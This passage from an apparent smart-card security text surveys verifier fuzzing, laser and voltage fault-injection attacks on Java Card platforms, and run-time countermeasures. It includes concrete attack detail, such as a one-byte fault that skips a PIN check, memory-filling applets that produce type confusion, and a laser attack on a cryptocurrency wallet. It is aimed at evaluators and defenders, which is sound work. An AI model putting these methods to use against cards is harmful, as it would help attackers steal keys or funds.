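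Their result is important even though it is a single finding. Dubreuil points out that an error in a virtual machine usually affects only that machine or a few others, while an error in the verifier may in theory be exploitable on any card that makes no further checks of its own. Most of the industry uses Oracle's verifier, so an attacker also has good reason to spend a year studying it.

Fuzzing a verifier is harder than fuzzing most programs. Many errors in an ordinary program cause a crash, but a verifier's most dangerous error is to accept a bad file, which looks the same as accepting a good one. The tester therefore needs a second program to check the verifier's result. In differential testing, the tester gives both programs the same input and investigates every disagreement. For a card, the evaluator could run each accepted applet on a defensive virtual machine. If the machine reports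 a type error, either it or the verifier is wrong. The two should come from different developers, since a shared misunderstanding would cause no disagreement.

Confirming a finding on a finished card is difficult because the tester sees only the card's replies. Bouffard and Lancia (2016), in *Fuzzing and Overflows in Java Card Smart Cards*, tried their attack on several cards without knowing how the cards worked internally. They could not tell where the redirected execution would land, so they wrote a function that works wherever execution enters it.

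*Taming Timing* (2026) applies differential testing to a related problem, the search for Java Card applets whose running time depends on the data they process. Measuring that time can reveal secrets. Such applets break no type rule, so a verifier accepts them. The method first looks for suspicious inputs on a simulator, then confirms them on real cards, using power-consumption traces to time the operation precisely. It found subtle weaknesses in applets already in use, including the Satochip cryptocurrency wallet.

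Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreter Memory Safety via Differential Fuzzing with a CHERI on Top*, tested MicroPython, a small version of Python for embedded chips, on ordinary hardware and on CHERI. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach. Some memory errors silently corrupted data or produced only weak symptoms on the ordinary hardware, but stopped the program at the faulty access on CHERI.

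A card often misbehaves without any visible sign. To help detect this, a maker with the source code of its virtual machine could compile it for CHERI and run large numbers of verified applets there, even if the finished card will use an ordinary processor. Any applet that causes a fault should go into a permanent collection. The maker should run the collection against every new version of the card's software, and the authority should run it against every new release of the verifier.

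## Testing a verified program against injected faults

Even if the verifier has no errors, the authority uses the right export files and the maker has written the virtual machine correctly, the card's security still depends on the processor doing exactly what its instructions specify. Anyone who holds the card can try to make the processor deviate from them by disturbing the chip while it runs.

Verification checks code once, before it runs. A fault can later change the stored code, the data it uses or the way the processor executes it. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, treat this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. They point out that every proof that Java's type rules are sound assumes the computer works correctly.

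Bouffard, Lanet and colleagues give a simple example in *Smart Card Research and Advanced Applications* (2011), a conference volume edited by Prouff. A payment applet checks the PIN and then debits the account. In the bytecode, the decision between debiting and refusing takes three bytes:

```
stored    60 00 3B    if the PIN check failed, jump to the refusal
altered   00 00 3B    do nothing, do nothing, discard the result
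```

If a fault sets the first byte to zero, the card reads the other two bytes as instructions. It then discards the result of the PIN check and goes on to the debit. The altered method still obeys the type rules, so it would pass even if the card ran a verifier again. Only a comparison with the original file would reveal the change.

### What a pulse does to the chip

A voltage pulse briefly disturbs the chip's power supply. Transistors then switch more slowly or at the wrong moment, and a circuit may store a wrong result at the next clock tick. The pulse affects the whole chip, so the attacker can choose when it acts but has little control over where. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held close to the chip induces currents in the wiring beneath the coil. The attacker then has some control over which part of the chip is affected, often without opening the package.

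A laser is the most precise of these tools. The attacker exposes the silicon and fires infrared light through its back, which temporarily changes the state of the transistors under the spot. A pulse can last a few nanoseconds.

An evaluator can rarely see what happened inside the chip and instead works with fault models, which are simplified descriptions of a fault's effect.

| Fault model | What changes | When the pulse must come | Where it must act |
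|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped instruction | The processor passes over one machine instruction or takes the wrong branch | Very close to that instruction | The processor's logic, or the whole chip with a voltage pulse |
| Corrupted value | A value changes on its way between memory and processor | During that read or write | The memory's access circuits, the wiring or a register |
| Altered memory cell | Stored code or data changes and stays changed | At any time between verification and use | The cell itself |

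Skipping a machine instruction does not necessarily skip a bytecode instruction. The virtual machine executes many machine instructions for each bytecode instruction, so skipping one may make the card use the wrong variable or omit a check, while the bytecode in memory remains unchanged.

Fault models also differ in how much control they give the attacker. Bouffard, Lanet and colleagues list several, from an attacker who flips one chosen bit at a chosen time to one who changes some variable at random without controlling the time or place. They considered single-bit control unrealistic because the memories of cards at the time used encryption or error-correcting codes. They assumed that an attacker can change one chosen byte at a chosen clock cycle. The byte becomes all zeros or all ones, or an unpredictable value if the memory is encrypted. A maker who claims a card resists faults should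 therefore say which model the claim assumes.

### A program that waits for a random error

Govindavajhala and Appel showed that an attacker who supplies the program may need hardly any control over the fault. Their Java program fills the computer's memory so that almost any flipped bit causes type confusion.

The program creates one object of class A and as many objects of class B as will fit. All the reference fields in the B objects point to the A object, as do nearly all the fields in the A object itself. The exception is its field b, which points to a B object. The program then repeatedly compares its stored references with the correct one. A mismatch means that a bit has flipped, and the program then reads field b through the damaged reference.

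The type rules guarantee that field b contains a reference to a B. But the damaged reference points to the wrong address, and since references to the A object fill most of the memory, the program almost certainly reads one of those. The virtual machine then treats this reference to an A as a reference to a B. As with type confusion on cards, the program can use this to read and write memory it does not own.

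The chance of success depends on which bit flips. References in this experiment had 32 bits and each object took up about 1,024 bytes.

| Flipped bit, counted from the lowest | Where the reference leads afterwards | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An address at which no reference can begin | Crash |
| 2–9 | Another place in the same object or a neighbouring one | Type confusion |
| 10–27 | The start of another object, almost always a B | Type confusion |
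| 28–31 | Outside the program's memory | Crash |

An attacker can thus use 26 of the 32 bits, or 81%. The upper limit of this range depends on the number of objects, and the program had created 422,066. Each doubling of that number adds roughly one more bit that leads to another object.

References to the A object took up about 86% of the program's 467 megabytes. Govindavajhala and Appel calculated that an attacker could exploit 70% of single-bit errors in the program's memory, which is 86% multiplied by 81%. The attack can also work when more than one bit flips. If six bits of one reference flip at random, the chance that all six are usable is still about one in four.

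They then tested the prediction on IBM's virtual machine by flipping random bits anywhere in the memory of a PC with 128 megabytes. The program could occupy only part of this memory, so they expected to succeed 32% of the time. They took over the virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%. On Sun's virtual machine, they predicted a success rate of 34% and succeeded in 112 of 292 trials, or 38%.

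Many of the other errors had no effect, so an attacker could wait for the next one. The attack then succeeds if a useful error comes before one that crashes the machine. For IBM's virtual machine, the estimated chance of this was 71%.

To cause real errors, the researchers opened a PC and put a 50-watt spotlight bulb about two centimetres from the memory chips. Between 80 and 100 degrees Celsius, the chips began to make isolated errors. The attack worked on both virtual machines after about a minute of heating. In about 15 trials on IBM's virtual machine, it succeeded roughly as often as they had predicted.

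"Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine" describes its attack as particularly relevant to smart cards, because their owners can heat or irradiate them for as long as they like, but it reports tests only on desktop PCs. Those PCs kept objects in ordinary RAM, and many PCs at the time had no memory error detection. A smart card has far less memory to fill with objects, and it keeps most of them in permanent memory, where a lamp is unlikely to flip a bit.

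### Defeating the check that the verifier relies on

Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin (2010) described the first attack of this kind on Java Card in *Attacks on Java Card 3.0 Combining Fault and Logical Attacks*. They targeted the Connected Edition of Java Card 3, a larger version of the platform that required every card to verify applets itself. On-card verification seemed to rule out ill-typed code, because the card would reject it even from someone with loading keys.

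Dubreuil reports using a laser to disturb the instruction that checks a downcast. The verifier has to leave this check to the virtual machine at run time, and its result depends on the check working. If a fault defeats the check, the applet continues with a reference of the wrong type, even though the verifier made no mistake.

Barbu, Thiebeauld and Guerin also described a second attack, which turns any method already on the card into malicious bytecode. They carried out their attacks on a then-recent device. Two years later, Julien Lancia wrote that hardly anyone had deployed the Connected Edition. He also noted that the attack used the edition's multithreading to interrupt the virtual machine, which made the laser's timing less critical. The exact method therefore does not carry over to ordinary cards, although they also check downcasts.

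*A Generic Approach for Protecting Java Card™ Smart Card Against Software Attacks* (Bouffard, 2014) credits Vétillard and Ferrari with pointing out that combined attacks make software attacks possible again. An evaluation laboratory may find that an ill-typed applet can read another applet's keys. If one fault can turn a verified applet into an ill-typed one, the laboratory can't dismiss this weakness just because the issuer verifies every applet, and has to assess how hard the fault is to produce.

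The next attack, described in *Combined Software and Hardware Attacks on the Java Card Control Flow* (Bouffard, Iguchi-Cartigny and Lanet, 2011), targeted a jump. It assumed a card with a partial verifier and used a laser to divert execution to the attackers' malicious bytecode. An attacker can hide such bytecode in an applet as operands, which run as instructions only if execution enters at the wrong byte.

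The attacked jump instruction stores its distance in two bytes. Dubreuil later calculated that if a fault replaced both with random values, the jump would reach a particular destination only once in 65,536 successful faults. Real faults are often less random, and more than one destination may be useful. Still, the calculation explains why later researchers tried to design applets in which almost any fault would make the attack work.

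### Changing a value on the stack

In *Java Card Operand Stack* (2011), Barbu, Duc and Hoogvorst attacked values as the virtual machine pushed them onto the operand stack. They used a laser on the back of a recent card with a Java Card 2.2.2 virtual machine. Their full paper, in the volume edited by Prouff, gives unusually precise success rates.

The researchers first tried to reverse a program's decision. The virtual machine represents true and false as numbers, and a conditional jump treats zero as false and any other number as true. They timed the laser to hit as a method returned true, trying to change the value to zero. After they had searched for good settings, this worked in 78.25% of 10,000 runs. They then readjusted the laser for the instruction that jumps on the opposite condition and succeeded in 70.92% of another 10,000 runs.

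They expected changing false to true to be at least as easy, because the attacker then does not need a particular number. This change is the more worrying one when the program is checking whether the user entered the right PIN.

This attack doesn't need a hostile applet, because the attacker can disturb a decision in one that the issuer installed. Blocking new applets therefore doesn't protect a card against such faults, although it does stop the attacker from installing code designed to exploit them.

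Their second experiment did need a hostile applet. Java Card 3 lets an applet use a shared object to check whether the user has entered the right password. The attacker loads an applet with many objects that have the same interface but always report that the password is right. When the victim applet fetches the genuine object, a fault changes the reference so that it points to one of the attacker's objects.

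The card in the experiment was too old to have these password interfaces, so the researchers used stand-in classes, with one genuine object and 256 false ones. Out of 10,000 runs:

- 8.74% gave the applet one of the false objects;
- 25.42% had no effect;
- 65.86% ended in an exception or a failure of the card.

At that rate, an attacker would need about 11 attempts on average, if the card survived the failures. Adding more false objects, up to 1,024, made little difference.

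The substitution breaks no type rule because the genuine and false objects offer the same interface. A defensive virtual machine that compared the object's type with the type the code expects would not detect the substitution. Repeating the password check would not help either, since both requests would go to the false object. Many software defences against faults repeat a decision, but a fault that strikes before the first decision can affect all the repeats too.

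In his doctoral thesis, *On the security of Java Card platforms against hardware attacks* (2012), Barbu concluded that suitable faults combined with malicious applets can break type safety, the intended order of execution and the separation between applets.

### Making the laser's position matter less

Finding the right spot on a chip to inject a fault takes time, and chips with sensors may react during the search. In *Java Card combined attacks with localization-agnostic fault injection* (2012), Lancia adapted Govindavajhala and Appel's method so that the attack would work with a fault almost anywhere in permanent memory.

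Lancia had to change the design because modern cards handle references differently. On a PC, a reference was the memory address of an object. On a card, it is usually an index into a table of objects that the virtual machine maintains. A flipped bit may therefore select a different entry in the table, rather than lead into the middle of an object. His applet creates one object of class A, whose fields are numbers, and many objects of class B, whose fields all refer to the A object. If a fault changes one of those references to another valid index, it selects a B object. The applet can then read and write that object's references as if they were numbers.

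Lancia calculated how to fill the memory most efficiently. If there are x objects with y references each, and a reference takes two bytes, then the references occupy 2xy bytes. Each object also needs a two-byte header, and the applet needs 17 bytes of code for every field it tests. On a chip with 80,000 bytes of permanent memory, 9,567 were already in use and the rest of the applet took 5,005. The total is

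2xy + 2x + 17y + 9,567 + 5,005 = 80,000 bytes.

Each additional object needs a header, and each additional field per object needs more test code. The best compromise is for the headers and test code to take up about the same space. With 519 objects of 61 references each, the headers take 1,038 bytes and the test code 1,037. The references fill 63,318 bytes, so a fault at a random place in memory has a 79% chance of hitting one.

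This is the chance of hitting a reference. The chance of a successful attack is lower, because the changed index must also belong to an existing object and the virtual machine must not detect the wrong type when the applet uses the reference.

Lancia tested the design only by simulation. He added a fault generator to Oracle's reference implementation and replaced bytes of its simulated memory with arbitrary values, 8,000 times at random places and 64,000 times while scanning through it. Faults in most of the memory produced type confusion. The simulation shows that the layout works as intended if a fault reaches the stored data, but it can't show how often a laser would cause such a fault on a chip that detects or corrects memory errors.

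### Making almost any wrong value useful

Dubreuil accepted that the attacker cannot choose the faulty value and arranged the applet so that nearly every value helps the attack. He used a laser to test two designs on real products whose protections he considered state of the art.

In the first design, an applet has an object with 255 fields. One field has the type that the code expects, and all the others refer to objects of a different class. The instruction that reads the field identifies it by a single byte. If a fault changes this byte, almost every possible new value selects a field of the wrong type. The applet stores the reference it obtains in permanent memory, so the attack needs to succeed only once. On each of two products from one manufacturer, Dubreuil obtained more than ten type confusions in fewer than 40,000 laser shots.

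The second design uses the instruction that returns from a subroutine, a block of code shared by several places in a method. One byte of this instruction specifies which local variable contains the return address. The applet fills the other local variables with numbers that the card would interpret as an address the attacker chose. The verifier accepts the applet because these are ordinary numbers and the instruction uses the one variable that holds a genuine return address. If a fault changes the byte so that it selects one of the other variables, the card jumps to the attacker's address.

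If all 256 values of the byte were equally likely, 255 would work for the attacker, whereas only one value takes an ordinary jump with a one-byte distance to a given destination. On most products, Dubreuil also put five return instructions in a row, so that a shot slightly too early or too late could still hit one of them. This left him with four fewer prepared variables.

He tried the second design on five products from four software manufacturers. The letter in each name below stands for the software manufacturer and the digit for the chip model.

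| Product | Usable local variables | Timing varied between runs | Illegal jumps per shot | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 238 | yes | under 1% | yes |
| A3 | 238 | yes | under 1% | yes |
| B3 | 110 | no | about 97% | yes |
| C2 | 233 | no | about 2% | none found |
| D2 | 200 | no | about 8% | none found |

Timing evidently mattered more than the number of prepared variables. B3 had the fewest variables, but its timing was very precise and repeatable, and nearly every shot worked. A3 has the same chip model as B3, but more than 99% of the shots on it failed. Dubreuil attributes the low success rates on A2 and A3 to their irregular timing. An evaluator therefore cannot infer a product's resistance from tests of another product with the same chip.

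On C2, the instruction referred to variable 234, but every successful laser fault made the card use variable 117, exactly half. Each variable takes two bytes, so the virtual machine doubles the number to find its position in memory. Dubreuil suggests that the fault made the processor skip the doubling. If he is right, the error looked like a corrupted byte in the applet but came from a skipped machine instruction in the virtual machine, so checking the stored applet for changes would not have revealed it.

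Illegal jumps made cards C2 and D2 execute the wrong code, but Dubreuil found no software weakness on them that would turn this into access to protected data, so the attack remained incomplete. Applets with hundreds of identical fields or variables also look unusual, so an authority that reviews code by hand might notice them.

### A single pulse on a certified chip

Faults remain a practical problem on current secure elements, as a 2026 attack shows. Ledger Donjon, the research team of the wallet maker Ledger, attacked a card-sized cryptocurrency wallet from Ledger's competitor Tangem. *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes a Samsung chip certified to EAL6+, the second-highest assurance level in the Common Criteria for evaluating security products.

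The chip runs Tangem's own firmware directly, without a Java Card virtual machine or third-party applets, so the researchers could not load a program designed to make faults useful. They targeted the check in the existing firmware that decides whether someone may set a new password without knowing the old one. A single nanosecond laser pulse at the right place and time made the card accept the new password, which gave whoever set it control of the owner's funds.

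Finding when and where to fire the laser took most of the effort. The team recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions during a permitted password change and a refused one, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. They then moved the laser across the chip while varying the time, power and length of the pulse. Hits on the flash memory and RAM either did nothing or triggered the chip's fault detection, probably because error-correcting codes protected both memories. The useful faults came from the logic that executes the software and looked like skipped instructions or wrong branches.

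This casts doubt on how well Lancia's method would work on such a chip, because it needs the laser to alter references in permanent memory. His calculation may still hold for chips with weaker memory protection. Dubreuil's designs seem less affected because they need only a wrong value during execution.

The chip also seemed to count faults, though the researchers could not see the firmware to confirm this. Unexpected writes to permanent memory often followed laser shots, and test cards stopped working for good after about 256 of these writes. By interrupting the power before most of the writes finished, the researchers extended a card's life under the laser from minutes to more than a day.

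After narrowing the search to the right region, they needed about an hour for the first success, then repeated it on two more cards. Once they knew the settings, every attempt in their tests succeeded, and each card took about two hours of work. Their equipment cost around $250,000. The attacker also has to cut the card open, so the owner would notice if it were returned. This offers little protection if the card has been stolen, or if the attacker is the lawful owner of a SIM and wants the operator's keys from it.

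Ledger has a commercial interest in a rival's weakness, but the account gives enough detail about the method and its limits to be credible. The team told Tangem about the problem on 10 February 2026. Cards already sold cannot receive new firmware, so Tangem cannot fix them.

### Measuring how a card responds

Before trying a complete attack, an evaluator should find out what faults the card allows. Barbu, Duc and Hoogvorst wrote a small applet to do this. It pushes a known number onto the stack and removes it, pushes a second known number while the laser fires, and then outputs the resulting value. They guessed that the pulse would stop the second number from being written completely. Some of the results were all zeros or all ones, and others contained pieces of one of the two numbers, as they had expected. But many had no recognisable connection with either number, so the experiment only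 partly confirmed their fault model.

Dubreuil used a similar method for his field-reading attack. He gave each object a different number, so the applet's reply showed which field the card had read. Applets like these need no hidden attack code and quickly show whether a more ambitious test is worth preparing.

The evaluator should report the search for settings separately from the success rate with those settings. The 78% for the reversed decision, the 97% on product B3 and Ledger Donjon's 100% all apply to settings that the researchers had already found. They are estimates of how often a repeated attack would succeed, perhaps on a second card of the same model, and don't measure how long the first success took.

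A low success rate can still leave a card vulnerable. Ten successes in 40,000 shots is a rate of one in 4,000, but a laser bench can fire that many shots automatically, and an attacker may need only one type confusion. The risk also depends on how many shots the card survives. If each shot counted as a detected fault and the card permanently stopped working after 256, an attacker with that success rate would have about a 6% chance of breaking any one card. The evaluator should therefore record how many sample cards the tests destroyed and whether interrupting the power prevented the card from counting faults.

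Tests should cover the card's own software as well as applets written to exploit faults. On a card that accepts new programs, the evaluator can combine a fault with any ill-typed behaviour that did damage in the earlier tests. On a closed card, the natural targets are the decisions that protect its secrets, such as PIN checks, password resets and the signature check on an operating system update.

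## Adding checks that run while the program runs

A verifier finishes before the applet starts, so it cannot catch the error when a laser pulse or a badly cancelled transaction later puts a number where a reference should be. The virtual machine can check each value as the applet uses it. Makers can add such checks because a well-typed applet behaves the same with or without them. But Java Card does not require them to check types this way, and none of the features Oracle lists as new in version 3.2 is a run-time type check. Makers have to decide what to check and how much speed and memory to give up for it.

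### Keeping numbers and references apart

A fully defensive virtual machine would repeat all the verifier's checks at every instruction. Lackner, Berlach and colleagues, in *Towards the Hardware Accelerated Defensive Virtual Machine* (2012), considered this too demanding for the cards of the time and reduced the types to two. One type covers numbers of every size, and the other covers object references and the return addresses of subroutines. Most bytecode instructions already show which type they expect. For example, Java Card uses different instructions to store numbers and references in local variables.

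The researchers enforced this rule in two ways. One virtual machine attaches a tag to every entry on the operand stack and in the local variables, and checks it whenever an instruction uses the entry. The other keeps numbers and references on separate stacks and in separate sets of local variables. Both also check that no instruction accesses memory past the ends of these areas.

Their example is a method that ends by returning the number 25. A fault sets one byte to zero, as in the earlier PIN example:

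```
intended   10 19 78    push the number 25, return it as a number
altered    00 19 78    do nothing, push a reference, return it as a number
```

With tags, the return instruction reads a reference where a number is required, and the card throws a security exception. With separate stacks, the return instruction reads from the number stack, which is empty, so the bounds check stops it. If an earlier number were still on that stack, the method would return it and the card would not detect the error. The result would be wrong, but the applet would still not have turned a reference into a number.

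With separate stacks, the virtual machine cannot determine which stack to use for a few instructions, such as the one that discards the top entry, because they do not specify a type. Lackner and colleagues propose replacing these instructions with typed versions when the applet is loaded, using instruction codes that Java Card leaves free. The verifier has already worked out the types needed for the replacement.

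Both designs distinguish only two types, so they can't catch every confusion. They allow an applet to read a byte array as a short array, because the applet uses a reference where the instruction expects one. They would also miss Dubreuil's attack on an object with 255 fields, in which the fault exchanges one reference for another. But they should stop his attack on subroutines, because it relies on the card using an ordinary number as a return address.

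Checks on the stack also leave objects unprotected. Bouffard, Lackner and colleagues demonstrated this in *Heap . . . Hop! Heap Is Also Vulnerable* (2014) on a card with a typed stack but no verifier. Their applet stored a reference in a field with one instruction and read it back as a number with another. Each value had the right type while on the stack. The researchers then changed an array's stored size and address so that it covered the whole memory, although the card returned zeros for the read-only part. To prevent this, the virtual machine has to tag fields too, or look up each field's declared type before using it.

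### Bounds, tables and headers

Bounds checks limit the damage when an applet treats data as the wrong type. An object bounds check compares the index of the requested field with the number of fields in the object, much as the card compares an array index with the array's length. Mostowski and Poll point out that this check is easy to add because the converter has already replaced field names with small numbers.

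A physical bounds check looks at bytes instead of elements. To read element i of a short array, the card fetches bytes 2i and 2i + 1, so it should require that

2i + 1 < size of the array in bytes.

In the earlier example of the ten-byte array, this check allows elements 0 to 4 and rejects element 5, so an applet cannot reach memory past the end of the array by treating it as an array of shorts.

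Both checks depend on the object's true size, which the card keeps in a header along with the object's type and owner. An applet that can write to the header can make any access look legal, so the header must be stored where no field or array access can reach it. The records that Hogenboom and Mostowski's applet rewrote were not protected in this way. Putting data in separate areas is not enough if nothing guards the boundary between them, as Farhadi and Lanet found with two adjacent stacks.

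On cards that look references up in a table, the table can also hold each object's size, type and owner. A forged reference can then lead only to a real object, and the firewall can check that object's actual owner.

How the card numbers the entries affects its resistance to faults. If a card numbers 500 objects from 0 to 499, changing one of the lowest nine bits of a reference usually selects another object, which Lancia's attack needs. Lackner and colleagues mention that the card could use random numbers as references instead. With 500 references spread over the 65,536 possible values, a random wrong value would match an object only 0.8% of the time. The lookup would be slower or need more memory. The owner check would still be necessary, because an applet that could try every value would find all the objects.

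A fault can also change the array header itself. Bouffard and his co-authors compared two protections. In the first, the card reads the header's size and address twice and compares the results. This made each array access 9% slower, and it fails if a strong laser has permanently changed the memory cell, because both readings then give the same wrong value. In the second, the card stores a one-byte checksum with each header and recalculates it on every access. This detects many permanent changes too, but it made each array access 22% slower. Over whole applets, the double reading added at most 0.5% to the running time and the checksum at most 1%.

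The researchers' checksum combines the header bytes with exclusive-or, so the result doesn't change if a fault flips the same bits in two bytes. For example, an array of length 257 has the length bytes 01 and 01. If a fault sets both to FF, the length becomes 65,535 and the checksum still matches. A stronger code would catch this. The researchers also warn that a checksum does not stop a logical attack, because an attacker who can write to headers can work out the method and compute a valid checksum. A code that depended on a secret key and the header's position would be harder to forge or copy.

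### Memory safety without full type safety

Instead of tracking every type, a maker can aim for a weaker guarantee: whatever an applet does, it reaches only memory that it is entitled to use. An ill-typed loyalty applet could then garble its own points but not read the bank's keys. To provide this, the virtual machine has to

- accept only references that its table contains;
- compare the actual bytes of each access with the object's real size;
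- check the owner on every access, whichever instruction makes it;
- keep stack entries and local variables inside the current method's memory;
- apply the same rules in library functions written in machine code.

The owner check has to cover every instruction because, on two of the cards from 2008, an applet could rewrite the applet identifiers with an array instruction instead of the normal field instruction.

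Memory safety is enough to separate parties that have their own applets and share nothing. But when an applet may use an object without being allowed to see or change all of it, such as a PIN that the whole card shares, the virtual machine also has to track what kind of object it is handling and which operations the applet may perform on it.

An evaluator should also consider the effect of adding new library functions. Full type checks ensure that a new function receives the right kind of object, but if the card enforces only memory safety, each function must include its own check, and one function that omits it can undo the guarantee.

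### What the prototypes cost

Leroy argued in 2002 that special hardware could speed up some of a defensive virtual machine's checks but would not reduce the memory needed to store the types. Two sets of prototypes have since measured the checks' effect on both running time and memory use. *A Defensive Virtual Machine Layer to Counteract Fault Attacks on Java Cards* (Lackner, Berlach and colleagues, 2013) describes the second set, which adds the rule that the card may fetch instructions only from the method currently running. The percentages are relative to a virtual machine without the checks.

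| Prototype | Extra running time | Extra memory for types |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, tags, in software | 115% | not given |
| 2012, separate stacks, in software | 42% | no tags needed |
| 2012, tags, with hardware support | 6% | 12.5% |
| 2012, separate stacks, with hardware support | 8% | no tags needed |
| 2013, tags packed into single bits, in software | 208% | 6.25% |
| 2013, a whole byte per tag, in software | 142% | 33% |
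| 2013, tags, with hardware support | 6% | 12.5% |

The software versions are slow because even a simple instruction needs several checks. To push a number from a local variable onto the stack, the virtual machine checks that the variable exists, that it contains a number and that the stack has room, then records the type of the new entry. With hardware support, special processor instructions pass the expected memory area and type to a protection unit, which checks them while the processor continues. Packing tags into single bits saves memory, but the processor must then extract the right bit each time.

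The results support Leroy on memory. The hardware version adds one bit to every eight-bit word of RAM, twice the proportion that packed tags need, while the software version needs tags only for the stack and local variables. On a chip with 32 kilobytes of RAM, of which 4 kilobytes hold stacks and variables, packed tags would take 256 bytes and the hardware bits would take 4 kilobytes. The 33% figure for whole-byte tags seems to be their share of the enlarged area, since adding one byte to every two increases the memory for those entries by 50%.

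The researchers measured individual bytecode instructions on a simulated 8-bit processor, so these figures do not predict how much slower a payment would be. An applet also spends time on encryption, communication and writing to permanent memory, which the type checks do not slow down. The array checksum, for example, slowed one instruction by 22% but a whole applet by 1% or less. Picking out single bits was also particularly slow on that processor and would probably be faster on an ARM core. Even so, a maker who cannot change the chip has good reason to consider separate stacks, which added about a third as much time as tags in the 2012 software versions.

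The checks require a modest amount of extra hardware. The 2012 prototypes added eight or nine processor instructions and 11 to 15 control registers, increasing the number of control registers by 52% to 71%. A maker who buys a finished processor core may not be able to add any of this.

### Detecting faults that break no type rule

Type and bounds checks detect a fault only if it leads to a wrong type or a forbidden access. Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not detect a skipped branch or a corrupted number, either of which can turn a refused PIN into an accepted one.

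If the fault changes the stored program, a code signature can reveal it. A tool on the developer's computer divides each method into blocks that run from start to finish without a jump, and calculates a checksum for each. The virtual machine recalculates the checksum as it runs the block. For example, the three bytes 60 00 3B that decided whether to debit the account give 5B when combined with exclusive-or. After the fault, the bytes are 00 00 3B and give 3B, so the card stops.

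A control-flow signature checks the order in which blocks of code run. The tool lists which blocks may follow each block, and the card stops if execution takes a path that is not on the list. This catches a jump into data or into the middle of another method. It does not catch a fault that sends a conditional branch the wrong way, because both paths are on the list. Lackner and colleagues add that signatures enlarge the applet and work only on virtual machines that understand them. Their own check, that instructions are fetched from the current method, needs no extra file but does not catch a wrong jump within that method.

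Neither signature helps if the fault makes the processor skip one of the virtual machine's own machine instructions, since the bytecode and its order are then correct. Some chips therefore run the same instructions on two cores, and a comparator stops the chip when their results differ. This roughly doubles the area of the core, though not of the whole chip. A voltage pulse can still disturb both cores in the same way, but running one a few clock cycles behind the other makes this less likely. Both cores also receive any wrong value from a memory they share, and error-detecting codes on that memory guard against this.

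A card without a second core can repeat sensitive decisions in software. *Dynamic Fault Injection Countermeasure* (Barbu, Andouard and Giraud, 2012) gives the example of an electronic wallet that credits or debits an amount depending on a true-or-false value. Any nonzero value counts as true, so almost any corruption of a zero leads to a credit. The applet therefore repeats the test before crediting, often enough that two faults in the same command should not force a credit. It does not repeat the test before a debit, because an attacker gains nothing from forcing one. The repeated tests add 30 bytes to the applet and take as long as six bytecode instructions. Repeating a long operation adds much more time. Comparing two arrays three times, for example, takes three times as long as comparing them once.

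Veneroso advises developers not to use 00 or FF as the reference value for a sensitive action. Faults often leave a byte at one of these values. If an applet represents "accepted" as 5A and "refused" as A5 and treats everything else as an attack, a fault has to flip all eight bits to turn one into the other.

### How much a second check adds

If one fault succeeds with probability p per attempt, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If the card makes a second, independent check that is equally hard to defeat, both faults succeed together with probability p², and the average rises to 1/p². Dubreuil's measured success rates suggest a realistic range for p, although he was altering instructions rather than skipping checks.

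| Success rate of one fault | Attempts with one check | Attempts with two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 8% | 12.5 | 156 |
| 2% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 | 16 million |

At one shot per second, 4,000 attempts take a little over an hour and 16 million take about 185 days. But a second check adds almost no protection when the first fault works 97% of the time, because repetition multiplies the existing difficulty. The maker first has to make a single fault unreliable.

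A limit on detected faults makes the second check more useful. With the limit of 256 shots considered earlier and a success rate of one shot in 4,000, an attacker would use up about 16 cards on average against one check and about 62,500 against two independent checks.

These figures are right only if the checks really are independent. Often one pulse can defeat both. If the card reads the PIN result from memory once and tests that copy twice, a fault in the copy defeats both tests, and the attacker is back to 1/p. Suppose more generally that a fault that defeats the first check also defeats the second with probability s, and that otherwise the attacker needs a second fault. The chance of success per attempt is then

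p × (s + (1 − s) × p).

With p = 1% and s = 0, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. If s is 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109, and the average falls to about 920 attempts. A small overlap therefore removes most of the benefit. The second check should read the original data again and preferably test it differently, such as by comparing it with an inverted copy.

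Repeatable timing causes a different problem, because the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. If a pulse defeats a check at only one of 1,000 moments, but always works at that moment, an attacker who guesses the moments for two checks at random has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. But if the card's response time or power consumption shows that the first check has been defeated, the attacker can find the two moments one after the other. That takes at most 2,000 attempts, after which the attack works every time. Ledger Donjon's attack on a single check also became repeatable once the team had found the right settings.

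Random delays are meant to prevent this. Dubreuil's low success rates on the products with irregular timing suggest that the delays help, although software differences may explain part of the gap.

The position of a random delay matters as much as its length. Suppose a delay moves a check to one of 100 equally likely moments. If each of two checks has its own delay, a pair of pulses hits both once in 10,000 attempts on average. If the only delay comes before the first check, the interval between the checks is fixed, so an attacker who spaces two pulses by that interval hits both once in 100 attempts. Even well-placed delays may fail against an attacker whose equipment can recognise the operation in real time from the chip's power consumption.

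### Letting an applet confirm a sensitive call

Since version 3.0.5, Java Card has offered applet developers a standard form of second check. Oracle's *Class SensitiveResult* describes how sensitive library functions, such as PIN checks, signature checks and array comparisons, store their result in a second place when they finish. The applet uses it as follows:

1. It calls the function, for instance to verify a signature, and receives true or false.
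2. If the answer is true, it asserts that the stored result is also true before granting the service.
3. If the answer is false, it asserts that the stored result is false.
4. In either case, it then resets the stored result.

If a fault changes the returned value from false to true, the stored result is still false and the assertion throws an exception. Barbu, Duc and Hoogvorst used this kind of fault to reverse a program's decision in over 70% of runs. If a fault skips the call, no result is stored and the assertion also fails.

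Step 4 is easy to forget. If the applet has verified one signature successfully and does not reset the result, a fault that skips the next verification leaves the old "true" in place, and the assertion passes. The card clears the result whenever it enters the applet through one of its standard methods, but not between two calls within the same command or when another applet's shared service returns. That service has to clear the result itself.

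The class does not help if a fault occurs inside the function before it produces a result, because both copies of the result are then wrong. A second fault can also skip the assertion. The class covers only the functions on Oracle's list, so developers have to protect their own methods and decisions in other ways. Veneroso's guidelines therefore recommend using it in sensitive applets alongside checks on the program's flow, and resetting the card or blocking the applet if the card finds an inconsistency.

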